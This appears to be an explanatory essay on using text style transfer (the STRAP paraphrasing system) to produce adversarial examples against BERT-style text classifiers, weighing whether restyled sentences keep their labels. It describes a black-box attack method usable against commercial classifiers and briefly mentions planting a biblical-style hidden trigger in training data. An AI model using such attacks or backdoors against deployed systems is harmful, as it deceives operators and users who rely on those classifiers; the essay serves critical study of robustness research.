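# Text style transfer as a source of adversarial examples for text classifiers

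## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and restyled sentences

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into predefined categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Text style transfer automatically rewrites a text in another style, such as that of scripture or a tweet, while trying to keep its meaning. Since 2021 researchers have used style transfer to make classifiers mislabel texts. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a one-line film review, "This is an infuriating film." A sentiment classifier, which predicts whether the reviewer liked the film, correctly marks it negative. When a style transfer system set to imitate the Bible rewrites the review as "How dreadful this movie is," the classifier marks it positive.

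Few readers would mistake the new sentence for praise. It resembles scripture in little more than its word order, but it expresses the same complaint in almost entirely different words. "Infuriating" has become "dreadful", "film" has become "movie", and the statement has become an exclamation.

### How classifiers learn and how researchers score them

*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes text classification as assigning predefined categories to free-text documents. A text's label is the category that people judge it to belong to. Developers train a model on a large set of labelled texts, adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions match the labels. They then run the model on a test set of labelled texts that were not used in training and report its accuracy, which is the share of test texts whose predictions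 match their labels. The test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so high accuracy is weak evidence about how the model will handle the same content in an unfamiliar form.

Qi and colleagues attacked three classifiers, known in this field as victim models. All three started as language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, from which they learned the regularities of English. BERT has 110 million parameters, DistilBERT 65 million and ALBERT 11 million, all small by present standards. The researchers trained each model on three tasks and recorded its performance on unaltered test texts.

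| | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | Hate speech | News topic (AG's News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | positive, negative | hateful, clean | world, sports, business, science and technology |
| Average length in words | 19.3 | 19.2 | 37.8 |
| Test texts | 1,821 | 1,999 | 7,600 |
| BERT accuracy | 91.71% | 92.35% | 91.23% |
| DistilBERT accuracy | 90.06% | 92.50% | 91.28% |
| ALBERT accuracy | 88.08% | 90.55% | 90.99% |

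The scores look alike, but the labels behind them differ a good deal in kind and in firmness.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They split 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Many whole sentences were arguably neutral. SST-2 leaves out the neutral ones and labels the rest positive or negative. The remaining sentences still include mild or mixed verdicts, and a small change of wording could flip a reader's judgment of some of these as well as the classifier's prediction.

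The hate speech data come from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018) counts a sentence as hateful only if it is a deliberate attack, aimed at a specific group of people, and motivated by aspects of that group's identity. A sentence in which the writer professes hatred of one named comedian counts as clean, because its target is an individual. Annotators agreed on about 91% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 to 0.63. The dataset has 1,119 hateful sentences and 8,537 clean ones. A program that always answered "clean" would be right about 88% of the time, so if the test set has the same proportions, the victim classifiers' accuracy of 90 to 93% is only about 2 to 5 percentage points better.

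AG's News is the easiest of the three to label. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun took the four largest categories from a collection of news articles and kept only each item's title and description, with 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items per category. That makes 120,000 training items, although the 2021 paper lists 128,000. In their experiments, a simple linear model that counted short sequences of words reached 92.4% accuracy, slightly higher than BERT in the style experiments six years later. Topic seems to show in vocabulary, since an item full of team names and scores is about sport regardless of its author or style.

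### What makes an example adversarial

Take a classifier *F* and a text *x* with true label *y*, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so that *F*(*x*) = *y*. An altered text *x′* is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

1. The true label of *x′* is still *y*.
2. The classifier gets it wrong: *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

Starting from a text the classifier already labels correctly avoids counting its ordinary mistakes as adversarial examples. Checking the second condition requires only running the classifier, but checking the first requires a person or a reliable substitute. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the ideal judge a labelling oracle, and note that researchers have found the broad definition hard to work with because it depends on one.

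Image researchers could limit the size of a change instead of asking people whether the picture still showed the same thing, because the eye can't see a small enough change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by adding noise to a photograph. The noise was equal in size to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount *ε* in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, the total changes a great deal even though no single pixel changes visibly.

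That substitution works only while the limit is tight. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 and got a 5. They also tested a digit classifier proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. When they altered images by hand within that limit, the model's answers matched human labels only 12% of the time, because the digits had changed and the answers had not. They also proved that building a distance measure that always reflects labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Such a measure would place every input closer to all inputs sharing its label than to any input with a different one, so it could be used to classify any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. No off-the-shelf similarity score can therefore be trusted to certify that a change has preserved the label.

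The tight limit is not available for text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that pixel values are continuous while words are discrete, and that a reader can see even a small edit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) go further in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, stating that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The size of an edit also reveals little about whether it changes the correct label. In an example from Morris, Lifland and colleagues, a review begins "Skip the film" and advises buying the soundtrack instead. Changing "film" to "films" flipped a BERT classifier from negative to positive, although the advice stayed the same. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" is also a one-word edit, but in this case the classifier should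 change its answer.

Preserving a sentence's meaning usually preserves its label, but Morris and colleagues give an exception directly relevant to style transfer. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Characters, words and whole sentences

Attacks on text differ in how much they rewrite. Character-level attacks introduce what look like typing errors. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the centenary of Soweto, and the classifier changed its label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%. Human readers coped much better with such changes, with a median labelling accuracy of 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on altered ones.

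Word-level attacks replace words with supposed synonyms, which is more likely to change a text's correct label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they allowed a swap only between words with the same part of speech and closely similar meanings, as measured by a model's word vectors. Under those rules they could change the classifier's prediction for only 41 review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Looser rules change more predictions but produce worse texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. The participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For two of the nine attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

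Sentence-level attacks, which include style transfer, rewrite the whole sentence. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, turned "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the predicted topic changed from World to Business. Compared position by position, four words differ and none is a synonym of the word it replaced, though the sentence means much the same, so counting edits is useless for a change like this. Rewriting this freely can also change the meaning. Another of their rewrites turned a report on a 15-month ban on live cattle exports to the United States into one on a 20-year ban on British beef imports around the world, and the prediction changed from Business to World. Xu and colleagues present the two versions as similar in meaning, but World may well be the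 correct label for the second.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model. HotFlip, a white-box attack, computes how each possible character change would affect the model's error and picks the most damaging one, without trying them all. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's predictions, and has to submit a text, read the result and try again. Each submission is called a query. StyleAdv, the attack by Qi and colleagues, is black-box, so it can be used against a commercial service whose workings are secret, if the service allows enough queries.

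### Flips, labels and causes

The attack success rate, or flip rate, is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds a rewrite that changes the classifier's prediction. Validity is the share of those successful rewrites that people judge to have kept the original label.

The flip rate depends heavily on how strictly an attack filters its rewrites. Morris and colleagues took a word-swapping attack called TextFooler, raised its similarity thresholds until people judged the swaps acceptable, and added a grammar check. With the same search procedure, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Without a validity figure, readers can't tell whether a reported flip rate came from a strict or a loose version of an attack.

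To show that classifiers are vulnerable to style, a study must establish how often predictions flip, whether the rewritten text keeps its original label, and whether style caused the flip. StyleAdv flipped more than 90% of predictions on film reviews. Human raters found that about half of the successful rewrites they examined had kept the original sentiment, but neither figure shows whether style caused the flips.

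An example from Qi and colleagues shows why the cause of a changed prediction needs separate evidence. The original review recommends a film about "hell houses" to anyone unfamiliar with them and concludes that "it's an eye-opener". The classifier labelled the original positive, along with versions in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics, but it labelled the tweet version negative. The tweet version contains no hashtags, abbreviations or slang. It lacks the word "great", which the other four versions added to "eye-opener", but the original lacks it too, so the missing word cannot be the whole explanation. The tweet version also makes the verdict the subject of the sentence ("This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea"), which takes for granted the praise that the original asserted, and it shortens "hell houses" to "hell". Any of these differences might have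 changed the prediction, and finding out which one did would require varying them one at a time.

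## What counts as style and what counts as content

The tweet version of the "hell houses" review reorders the original's clauses and drops the noun "houses". Attributing the changed prediction to style requires knowing which of those changes are style and which are content. Qi and colleagues define style as the common patterns of word choice and sentence structure "that are independent from semantics", or meaning. They trace the definition to Hovy (1987) and to DiMarco and Hirst (1993), whose paper is titled *A computational theory of goal-directed style in syntax*. A writer who picks a style to reach a goal is presumably telling the reader something by that choice, so "independent" may be stronger than the older work supports.

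Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), who built the STRAP paraphrasing system that Qi and colleagues used to produce their rewrites, define style more cautiously. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* "loosely" defines it as patterns of word choice and syntax that are distinct from a sentence's content, and a footnote places those patterns "within the space of quasi-paraphrases". Quasi-paraphrases, a concept from Bhagat and Hovy (2013), are differently worded sentences that mean approximately the same thing. "This is an infuriating film" and "How dreadful this movie is" would probably qualify, although "infuriating" and "dreadful" differ slightly in meaning.

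Krishna and colleagues concede that the distinction between style and content "is not universally accepted". They defend it as necessary for practical uses of style transfer, such as simplifying texts, helping people write and disguising who wrote something. A tool that changes wording but not meaning would be useful for these purposes, but that isn't evidence that wording and meaning can be separated. Qi and colleagues nonetheless argue from the definition that because style is independent of meaning, it must be irrelevant to most language-processing tasks.

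### One content in several wordings

The everyday idea of style favours the definition. According to Lancaster University's *Style*, part of an online course on language, a person can have a style only where there are "alternative ways of doing the same thing", such as eating an ice cream cone. For the verbal equivalent, the Lancaster University course offers five reports of a death, running from informal to formal:

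- The filly has snuffed it.
- The nag has kicked the bucket.
- The stallion has met his maker.
- The horse has died.
- The steed has expired.

According to the course, the varying words refer to "roughly the same thing". "Roughly" is needed because even these sentences, which were written to show pure variation in style, differ in content when read closely. A filly is a young female and a stallion is an adult male, so no single animal fits both sentences. "Nag" insults the horse, and "met his maker" implies that the horse had a creator.

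Formality is a matter of register, a style tied to a kind of occasion or text. Small ads in newspapers have their own register, which leaves out grammatical words to save space. Katie Wales gives the example "Home wanted for German shepherd. House-trained." in *A Dictionary of Stylistics* (2011). Other styles belong to a person, a period or a community. In 1969, the linguists Crystal and Davy sorted influences on style into eight dimensions, including the writer's individuality, dialect, period, profession and social standing (Křístek, *British theories of style*, 2012).

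The eleven styles that Krishna and colleagues collected for STRAP span these dimensions. Shakespeare and James Joyce are individual authors, and three others are periods of American English. Another consists of tweets in African American English, a dialect. The Bible, song lyrics, romantic poetry and transcribed conversation are kinds of text. Krishna and colleagues chose styles that people can easily recognise from a single sentence, and defined each one by a collection of texts rather than a list of patterns.

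Collections of texts differ in subject matter as well as style. Krishna and colleagues ran sentences from eleven collections through a paraphraser meant to strip out style, then trained a classifier on the results. The classifier still identified the right collection for 65.8% of sentences, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It may have picked up some leftover style, but it probably also relied on subject matter, since scripture mentions God more often than tweets do. A system that learns "biblical style" from the Bible has no obvious way to separate the Bible's style from its subject matter.

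The definition rests on a view that literary scholars call dualism, which holds that form and content are separable, so a writer can express the same content in different ways. Wales's example is a pair of requests, "Would you kindly disengage your mobile phone" and "Please switch your phone off". Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short used a version of this idea in *Style in Fiction* (1981), a standard introduction to the language of English prose fiction. Křístek reports that they counted a choice of language as stylistic only if it was between alternative ways of expressing the same subject matter. By that rule, replacing "film" with "movie" is a stylistic choice, but shortening "hell houses" to "hell" changes the content, because a hell house is a theatrical show put on by a church.

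### Where the wording carries meaning

Monists reject the separation of style and content and hold that any change of form changes the content too. Wales lists the New Critics, a literary school, among them. She also records doubts about the separation in her entry on dualism, because different wordings carry different connotations even in ordinary speech, and journalists and advertisers exploit them. With poetry, where form matters as much as content, she thinks the idea that two versions of a poem share an underlying meaning "really means very little".

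Wales's doubt about poetry is relevant to StyleAdv, where four of the five styles are Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics, but it doesn't apply directly. She is describing what a poem loses when someone rewords it, while StyleAdv turns plain prose into something like verse. Less of the original may depend on its exact form, but the new form adds connotations.

Word order alone can convey a good deal of meaning. *Style in Fiction Revisited* (Leech, 2007) analyses the opening of *Great Expectations*, where the narrator recalls standing in a churchyard as a child. One long sentence names the things around him and ends with "the small bundle of shivers", afraid and beginning to cry, who "was Pip". The subject of that last clause has fourteen words and its complement has one. English writers normally put long phrases after short ones and save new or important information for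 the end, so by that standard the clause should begin with "Pip was". Dickens departs from the norm on length in seven parallel clauses. Leech argues that this order lets the reader follow a child as he learns to connect what he sees with the names he has heard, and finally recognises himself. Putting "Pip" first would lose that sense of discovery, even though the facts would be the same.

The same principle helps explain why the tweet version of the "hell houses" review seems to take its praise for granted. The original puts its verdict last, where English readers expect new information, and the tweet version puts it first. A dualist can fairly say that both sentences describe the film as an eye-opener and that the rest is style. But word order affects how firmly the verdict comes across, and someone judging whether a review is favourable may respond to that.

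Leech does not side with the monists. He cites an experiment in which Emmott, Sanford and Dawydiak altered passages of text to track what readers attended to. The method picked up features that stood out linguistically, but apparently not those that mattered to the story. Leech asks whether this reflects a psychological difference between how something is said and what is said, in which case dualism "cannot be totally dismissed". He does not answer the question, and an experiment on attention is weak evidence for a theory of meaning.

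Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups and settings, object on different grounds. Krishna and colleagues cite Eckert (2008) for the view that style and semantics are inseparable. In a later article, Eckert (2012) argues that variation in language "does not simply reflect, but also constructs, social meaning". Her first example is William Labov's 1963 study of Martha's Vineyard, which found that the pronunciation of a single vowel had taken on local ideological significance. Podesva's *Three Sources of Stylistic Meaning* reports that researchers in this tradition find it most useful to treat a style as "a socially meaningful clustering of features". On this definition, a style cannot be independent of all meaning.

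The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". Social meaning concerns who is speaking and what kind of person they present themselves as. Most of it can change without affecting whether a reviewer liked a film or whether a news item is about sport, so a dualist can accept Eckert's point and still expect those labels to stay the same. Hate speech is a harder case, since annotators have to decide whether a sentence attacks a group because of its identity, and a rewrite in another group's dialect changes who seems to be talking. Qi and colleagues left African American English out of their five styles, but STRAP can produce it. In one published sample, it turned the lyric "It's a good thing you don't have bus fare" into "It's a good thing u aint gettin no ticket".

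### Style transfer and attribute transfer

Scholars have never settled on one definition of style. Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch (2015), in *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies*, found six kinds of definition recurring in German, Dutch and French scholarship since 1945. One treats style as a choice among "more or less synonymous" alternatives, which is close to what the attackers mean by the term. Another treats it as an expression of the writer's individuality, subjectivity or emotional attitude. A third includes any property of a text that a computer can measure. If style includes emotional attitude, a reviewer's dislike of a film is part of the review's style, and a program that changed it to enthusiasm would be performing style transfer.

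Krishna and colleagues argue that recent work conflates style transfer with attribute transfer, which changes a property of the meaning, for instance by replacing the words that carry a review's sentiment. They therefore left out datasets for changing sentiment, gender or political slant, and tested their system, STRAP, only on tasks meant to preserve meaning, such as making informal sentences formal. Even on the formality task, human raters accepted fewer than 25% of the outputs from two leading systems as paraphrases of the inputs.

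An attack on a sentiment classifier gives a meaningful result only if sentiment counts as content, which the rewrite must preserve. The attacker records a success when *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, and this test assumes that the rewrite *x′* still has the true label *y*. Suppose the rewriting turns every negative review into a positive one and every positive review into a negative one. A perfect classifier would label every rewrite correctly, and the attacker would record a success rate of 100%. A classifier that labeled every review "positive" would look perfectly robust, because its predictions would never change.

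Qi and colleagues write that in theory any text style transfer model would work in their attack. That is true only under the narrow definition of style transfer, since many systems published under that name were built to change sentiment. Qi and colleagues say they chose STRAP partly because it would not change attributes such as sentiment. Krishna and colleagues designed STRAP to avoid such changes, but they scored its outputs on overall similarity of meaning and did not check sentiment separately.

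### The argument that restyling keeps the label

Qi and colleagues give their reasoning in a couple of sentences. Written out with the step they leave to STRAP, it runs:

1. Style is independent of meaning.
2. The label depends only on meaning.
3. The rewriting system changes only style.
4. Therefore the rewritten text has the same label as the original.

The argument is valid if meaning stays exactly the same. Let *m*(*x*) be the meaning of a text and *g* the rule by which people assign labels to meanings, so that *y* = *g*(*m*(*x*)). If *m*(*x′*) = *m*(*x*), then *x′* must also have the label *y*. But quasi-paraphrase requires only that *m*(*x′*) be close to *m*(*x*), and near the boundary between two labels, a small change in meaning can change the label. A rave review can lose much of its meaning and keep its label, while a lukewarm one may change label after losing a single word. The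 looser definition therefore makes it easier to accept that style and meaning are separable, but it no longer guarantees that every text keeps its label.

The premise that labels depend only on meaning clearly fails for some tasks, such as identifying an author or telling Early Modern English from Modern English, and Qi and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to "most" tasks. The premise is much more plausible as a description of how people judge sentiment and news topic, even if style and label are statistically linked in a particular dataset.

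Krishna and colleagues tested whether style transfer changes only style by showing annotators 150 pairs of original and rewritten sentences for each system and task. At the setting that best preserved meaning, the annotators accepted 76.0% of STRAP's rewrites as paraphrases on the formality task and 79.3% on the Shakespeare task. These rates were far better than those of earlier systems, but more than a fifth of STRAP's rewrites still had a different meaning.

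Individual rewrites show more precisely where the argument fails. The examples below are published samples of STRAP's output, and none is a successful adversarial example. One comes close to the dualist ideal of changing style while keeping content the same. To turn a sentence of recent American English into romantic poetry, STRAP changed "I don't know why, but I sensed there was something wrong" to "Something felt wrong; I knew not why". The rewrite changes the order and phrasing but keeps the unease and the puzzlement about its cause. It also moves the speaker's puzzlement into the past, which hardly matters.

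Elsewhere in their paper, Qi and colleagues used biblical style to plant a hidden trigger in a classifier's training data. One review in that data reads "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth." STRAP's biblical version calls the film "a mighty work of the lord" and then "a mighty work of power and truth".

The rewrite keeps the praise, the word "work" and the claim to truth, but it changes "force" to "power", drops "stunning" and "lyrical", and adds a divine author. "Lyrical" was the most specific thing the reviewer had said about the film. Qi and colleagues overstate the case when they say that samples like this one preserve the original meaning well, because the system plainly changed more than style. The word "lord" also casts doubt on the premise that style is independent of meaning. It is frequent in the Bible, so a count of word choices would assign it to biblical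 style, but it also refers to God, whom the reviewer never mentioned. The label is still correct, because anyone would take the new sentence as praise, so the argument's conclusion is true here although two of its premises are doubtful.

Something similar happens to a negative review from the same set. The original calls a film "a shameless sham" meant to "cash in on the popularity of its stars". In the biblical version, the film is "a shameless device" and its makers hope to profit from "the fame of the stars". The rewrite loses the accusation of fakery along with the word "sham", but it keeps the contempt. A label with only two values captures much less than a review's full meaning, so a rewrite can be a poor paraphrase and still be a fair test of a sentiment classifier.

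Krishna and colleagues give a harder case, in which STRAP rewrote the tweet "Its so disrespectful I hate itttttt" as a line of romantic poetry, "For 'tis so rude, I have a sick regard,". The new line is in iambic pentameter and ends on a comma, as a line from the middle of a poem might. "Rude" is a fair substitute for "disrespectful". But "I hate itttttt" has become "I have a sick regard", which loses both the hatred and its object. "A sick regard" is not an English idiom, and it might suggest disgust, illness or, because "regard" for someone usually means esteem, an unhealthy fondness.

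Stretching a word, as the six *t*'s do, is a habit of people who write tweets, so it counts as style under the attackers' definition. But it also shows how strongly the writer feels, and some of that feeling is lost in a formal poem, which could not keep the stretched spelling. This weakens the claim that style is independent of meaning, especially for sentiment classification, where feeling is the meaning that matters. The phrase "sick regard", however, is the rewriting system's fault, because English verse has plenty of ways to express hatred. The whole line is still negative, but only because it keeps the word "rude". A reader who saw just the second half could not be sure it was negative.

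One failure that Krishna and colleagues list occurred when STRAP rewrote a tweet, "Knoxville aint for me", in the style of transcribed conversation. It first paraphrased the tweet as "I'm not in Knoxville" and then produced "i don't know Knoxville". The result sounds like speech and still concerns the speaker and the city, but it expresses ignorance instead of mild dislike. If the tweet had been a film review in SST-2, its label would have been negative. The rewrite expresses no opinion, and SST-2 has no neutral label, so neither label the classifier could give would be correct.

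## How a sentence is rewritten in another style

The Knoxville tweet changed meaning twice because STRAP rewrites every sentence twice, first into plain English and then into the target style. It goes through plain English because paired examples are scarce. A program could learn style transfer directly from pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles, as translation programs learn from texts and their translations. Such pairs exist for Shakespeare, whose plays have modernised versions, but there is no large set pairing tweets with scripture. Plenty of text exists in each style separately, though, and Krishna and colleagues found a way to make the missing pairs from it.

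### Removing a style and putting it back

Take a collection of sentences in one style, such as the Bible.

1. A paraphraser rewrites each sentence *x* in the collection, giving *z* = f_para(*x*). The paraphrase *z* should keep the content of the verse and lose its biblical style.
2. A second model, the inverse paraphraser f_inv, receives *z* and learns to reproduce *x*. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the words of the original verse. Each style has its own inverse paraphraser.
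3. To restyle a new sentence *s*, STRAP paraphrases it and passes the result to the inverse paraphraser for the target style. The output is f_inv(f_para(*s*)).

During training, the biblical inverse paraphraser receives only paraphrased verses, but in the third step it may receive a paraphrased tweet. The method therefore works only to the extent that a paraphrased tweet resembles a paraphrased verse, so the paraphraser has to remove as much style as it can.

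Both kinds of model are versions of GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. To train the paraphraser, Krishna and colleagues started with about 50 million pairs of English sentences produced by back-translation. In each pair, one sentence is an existing English translation of a Czech sentence, and the other is a translation program's English version of the same Czech sentence. Many pairs share much of their wording, which encourages a model to copy its input, and many others differ in meaning, so Krishna and colleagues kept only about one pair in 700.

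| Filter, in order of use | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| None | 51.41 million |
| Meanings must be similar | 30.49 million |
| Few shared three-word sequences | 9.03 million |
| Few shared words | 1.96 million |
| Shared words in a different order | 112,010 |
| Similar lengths | 82,640 |
| English only | 74,550 |

The word-order filter was the strictest, removing about 94% of the remaining pairs. It kept a pair only if the shared words were at least 50% shuffled, where 0% means the same order and 100% means the reverse order.

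The diversity filters made the paraphraser change sentences more. On the eleven-style corpus, its paraphrases had a word overlap of 49% with the originals, and the shared words were 27% shuffled. For a paraphraser trained without the filters, the overlap was 72% and the shuffling 6%. The filtered version also lost more meaning before STRAP added any new style, scoring 72.5 out of 100 on an automatic similarity measure, compared with 83.9 for the unfiltered version.

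Paraphrasing a sentence makes its original style harder to identify. A classifier trained to tell eleven styles apart correctly labelled 88.9% of original sentences but only 42.5% of their paraphrases, or 51.5% when a less diverse paraphraser produced them. Part of this drop must come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with paraphrases, because a version trained on paraphrased text reached 65.8%.

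The method depends heavily on its first step, paraphrasing the original sentence. When Krishna and colleagues skipped this step and gave the original sentence directly to the inverse paraphraser, the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style fell from 67.7% to 27.5% on a formality task and from 71.7% to 40.1% on a Shakespeare task.

### Scoring a rewrite

That share is the style accuracy, the first of three automatic measures. The second, similarity, compares the meaning of the rewrite with that of a human-written reference, or with that of the input if there is no reference. A model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The third, fluency, is the share of rewrites that another classifier labels as grammatical.

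Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier papers and found that 15 had measured similarity by counting shared word sequences, usually with a score called BLEU. This penalises a system for changing words, which is most of what restyling involves. *RT-SFT* (2026) still uses BLEU to measure content preservation.

The measures of style, similarity and fluency are each easy to satisfy alone. A program that answered every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" would score very well on Shakespearean style and fluency, and one that copied its input would score well on similarity and fluency. Researchers who averaged each measure over the whole test set and then combined the averages could not detect a mixture of these two tricks. Suppose a program copies one sentence, scoring 0 for style, 1 for similarity and 1 for fluency. For another, it outputs an unrelated sentence from the target collection,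 scoring 1, 0.1 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.55 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.65, although the program restyled neither sentence.

Krishna and colleagues proposed multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging:

*J* = (1/*N*) Σ ACC(*x*) · SIM(*x*) · FL(*x*)

*N* is the number of test sentences. ACC and FL are each 0 or 1, so a sentence in the wrong style or with broken grammar contributes nothing. In the two-sentence example, *J* is 0.05.

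They then built the cheating program and ran it on the formality task. It copied 40% of the inputs and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. The table compares its scores with those of STRAP and two earlier systems, UNMT (2019) and DLSM (2020), on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Formality task | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
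| Copy or retrieve | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human-written references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

On the old combined score, the cheating program narrowly beat both UNMT and DLSM on the formality task but beat only UNMT on the Shakespeare task. It scored far below both systems on *J*. STRAP more than doubled the earlier *J* scores on both tasks, scoring 34.7 on Shakespeare against DLSM's 16.3. On formality, its style accuracy was lower than either system's, but it did better on meaning and grammar. Much of that advantage came from GPT-2's pretraining, since a version built on models trained from scratch scored only 43.8 for similarity on formality, below UNMT.

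### Eleven styles and the cost of variety

The formality and Shakespeare tasks each involve only two styles. For a harder test, Krishna and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from each of their eleven styles and rewrote them in each of the other ten. The style classifier recognised the intended style in 48.4% of the rewrites, and 71.1% counted as fluent. Average similarity to the input was 63.5, and *J* was 20.7.

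These averages hide large differences between the five styles that Qi and colleagues later used to attack classifiers.

| Target style | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 52.5 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 21.3 |
| Romantic poetry | 62.4 | 60.3 | 51.8 | 16.2 |
| Song lyrics | 53.4 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 26.0 |
| Shakespeare | 52.1 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 16.6 |
| Tweets | 28.9 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 13.7 |

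Fewer than three in ten of STRAP's tweet rewrites were recognisable as tweets, so the unconvincing "tweet" version of the "hell houses" review is fairly typical. Some of the failures were close, because the classifier often confused tweets with African American English tweets, and lyrics with poetry. Still, when a "tweet" rewrite changes a prediction, that is poor evidence that the style of tweets caused the change. Biblical rewrites are recognisable more often, about half the time, but they stray furthest from the original meaning.

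The fluency scores come from a grammar classifier that accepted only 40.2% of genuine lines of romantic poetry, a lower share than it accepted of STRAP's imitations. A low fluency score for poetry probably reflects the classifier's training more than STRAP's performance.

STRAP can also produce many versions of one sentence, which helps when searching for one that fools a classifier. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so it produces the same output each time. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen value *p*, so a higher *p* admits less likely words.

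| Eleven-style test | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (*p* = 0) | 40.1 | 67.4 | 78.4 | 19.6 |
| *p* = 0.6 | 48.4 | 63.4 | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 15.8 |

Choosing each next word more randomly strengthens the target style but also produces more wrong words and broken sentences. A likely explanation is that the most probable next word is usually an ordinary one, so words such as "thou" appear more often when the model chooses less probable words.

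### Where the meaning goes

STRAP's two steps fail in different ways, and the intermediate paraphrase usually shows which one went wrong. In one example, Krishna and colleagues used it to turn a line of Shakespeare, "Have you importuned him by any means?", into biblical English. "Importuned" means pestered with requests, but the paraphraser produced "did you ever try to import him?" The inverse paraphraser then correctly changed the style, giving "hast thou ever tried to import him?", but kept the first step's error.

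The paraphraser also drops words. It turned "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" into "the machine is made of straw", which the inverse paraphraser then rewrote as a tweet, "Machine made of straw." The inverse paraphraser never receives the original sentence, so it could not restore "carbon". Losing that word could matter to a news topic classifier, since it is one of the few in the sentence that suggest science.

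In a third case, a speaker in a transcribed conversation mentioned classes "out at uh Ray Hubbard". The paraphrase kept the name, but the inverse paraphraser for Shakespeare wrote "They do offer a course at the house of the Dukedom." Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce what is typical of its training text, where dukes are common and Ray Hubbard never appears. The training method may encourage such inventions. When a paraphrase has lost a detail of the original verse or line, the inverse paraphraser cannot recover it from the input, so it learns to supply a plausible one.

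Style transfer can also change the meaning of an idiom. The tweet "The way this is set up has me dying" probably expresses amusement or exasperation, but STRAP's biblical version is "This death cometh because of this." The grammar is biblical, but the sentence is now about death, which changes the content that a sentiment classifier has to judge.

### Asking a language model instead

Adding a style to STRAP means collecting thousands of sentences and training another model. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) replaced both steps with a written instruction to LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. Given only the instruction, the model returned no usable rewrite 25.4% of the time, sometimes because it continued the conversation instead, for instance by complimenting the user's writing. The failure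 rate fell to 0.6% when they put several examples of unrelated rewriting tasks before the instruction, which showed the model what form an answer should take without showing it the target style.

Human raters scored the results almost as highly as the researchers' own rewrites for style, meaning and fluency. The standard for meaning was lenient because the raters had instructions not to penalise changes that the requested style required. The model's rewrites averaged 107 characters, compared with 66 for the originals and 82 for the human versions. Reif and colleagues report that the model frequently invented content. When asked to make a sentence about an old man in a "weatherbeaten brown coat" more melodramatic, it left out the coat and described "the light of life faded from his sunken eyes".

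When Reif and colleagues asked the model only for a paraphrase, raters still judged the output to be more formal and more melodramatic than the original. A prompted rewrite may therefore combine the requested style with the model's default style, which makes it harder to tell which of the two affected a classifier.

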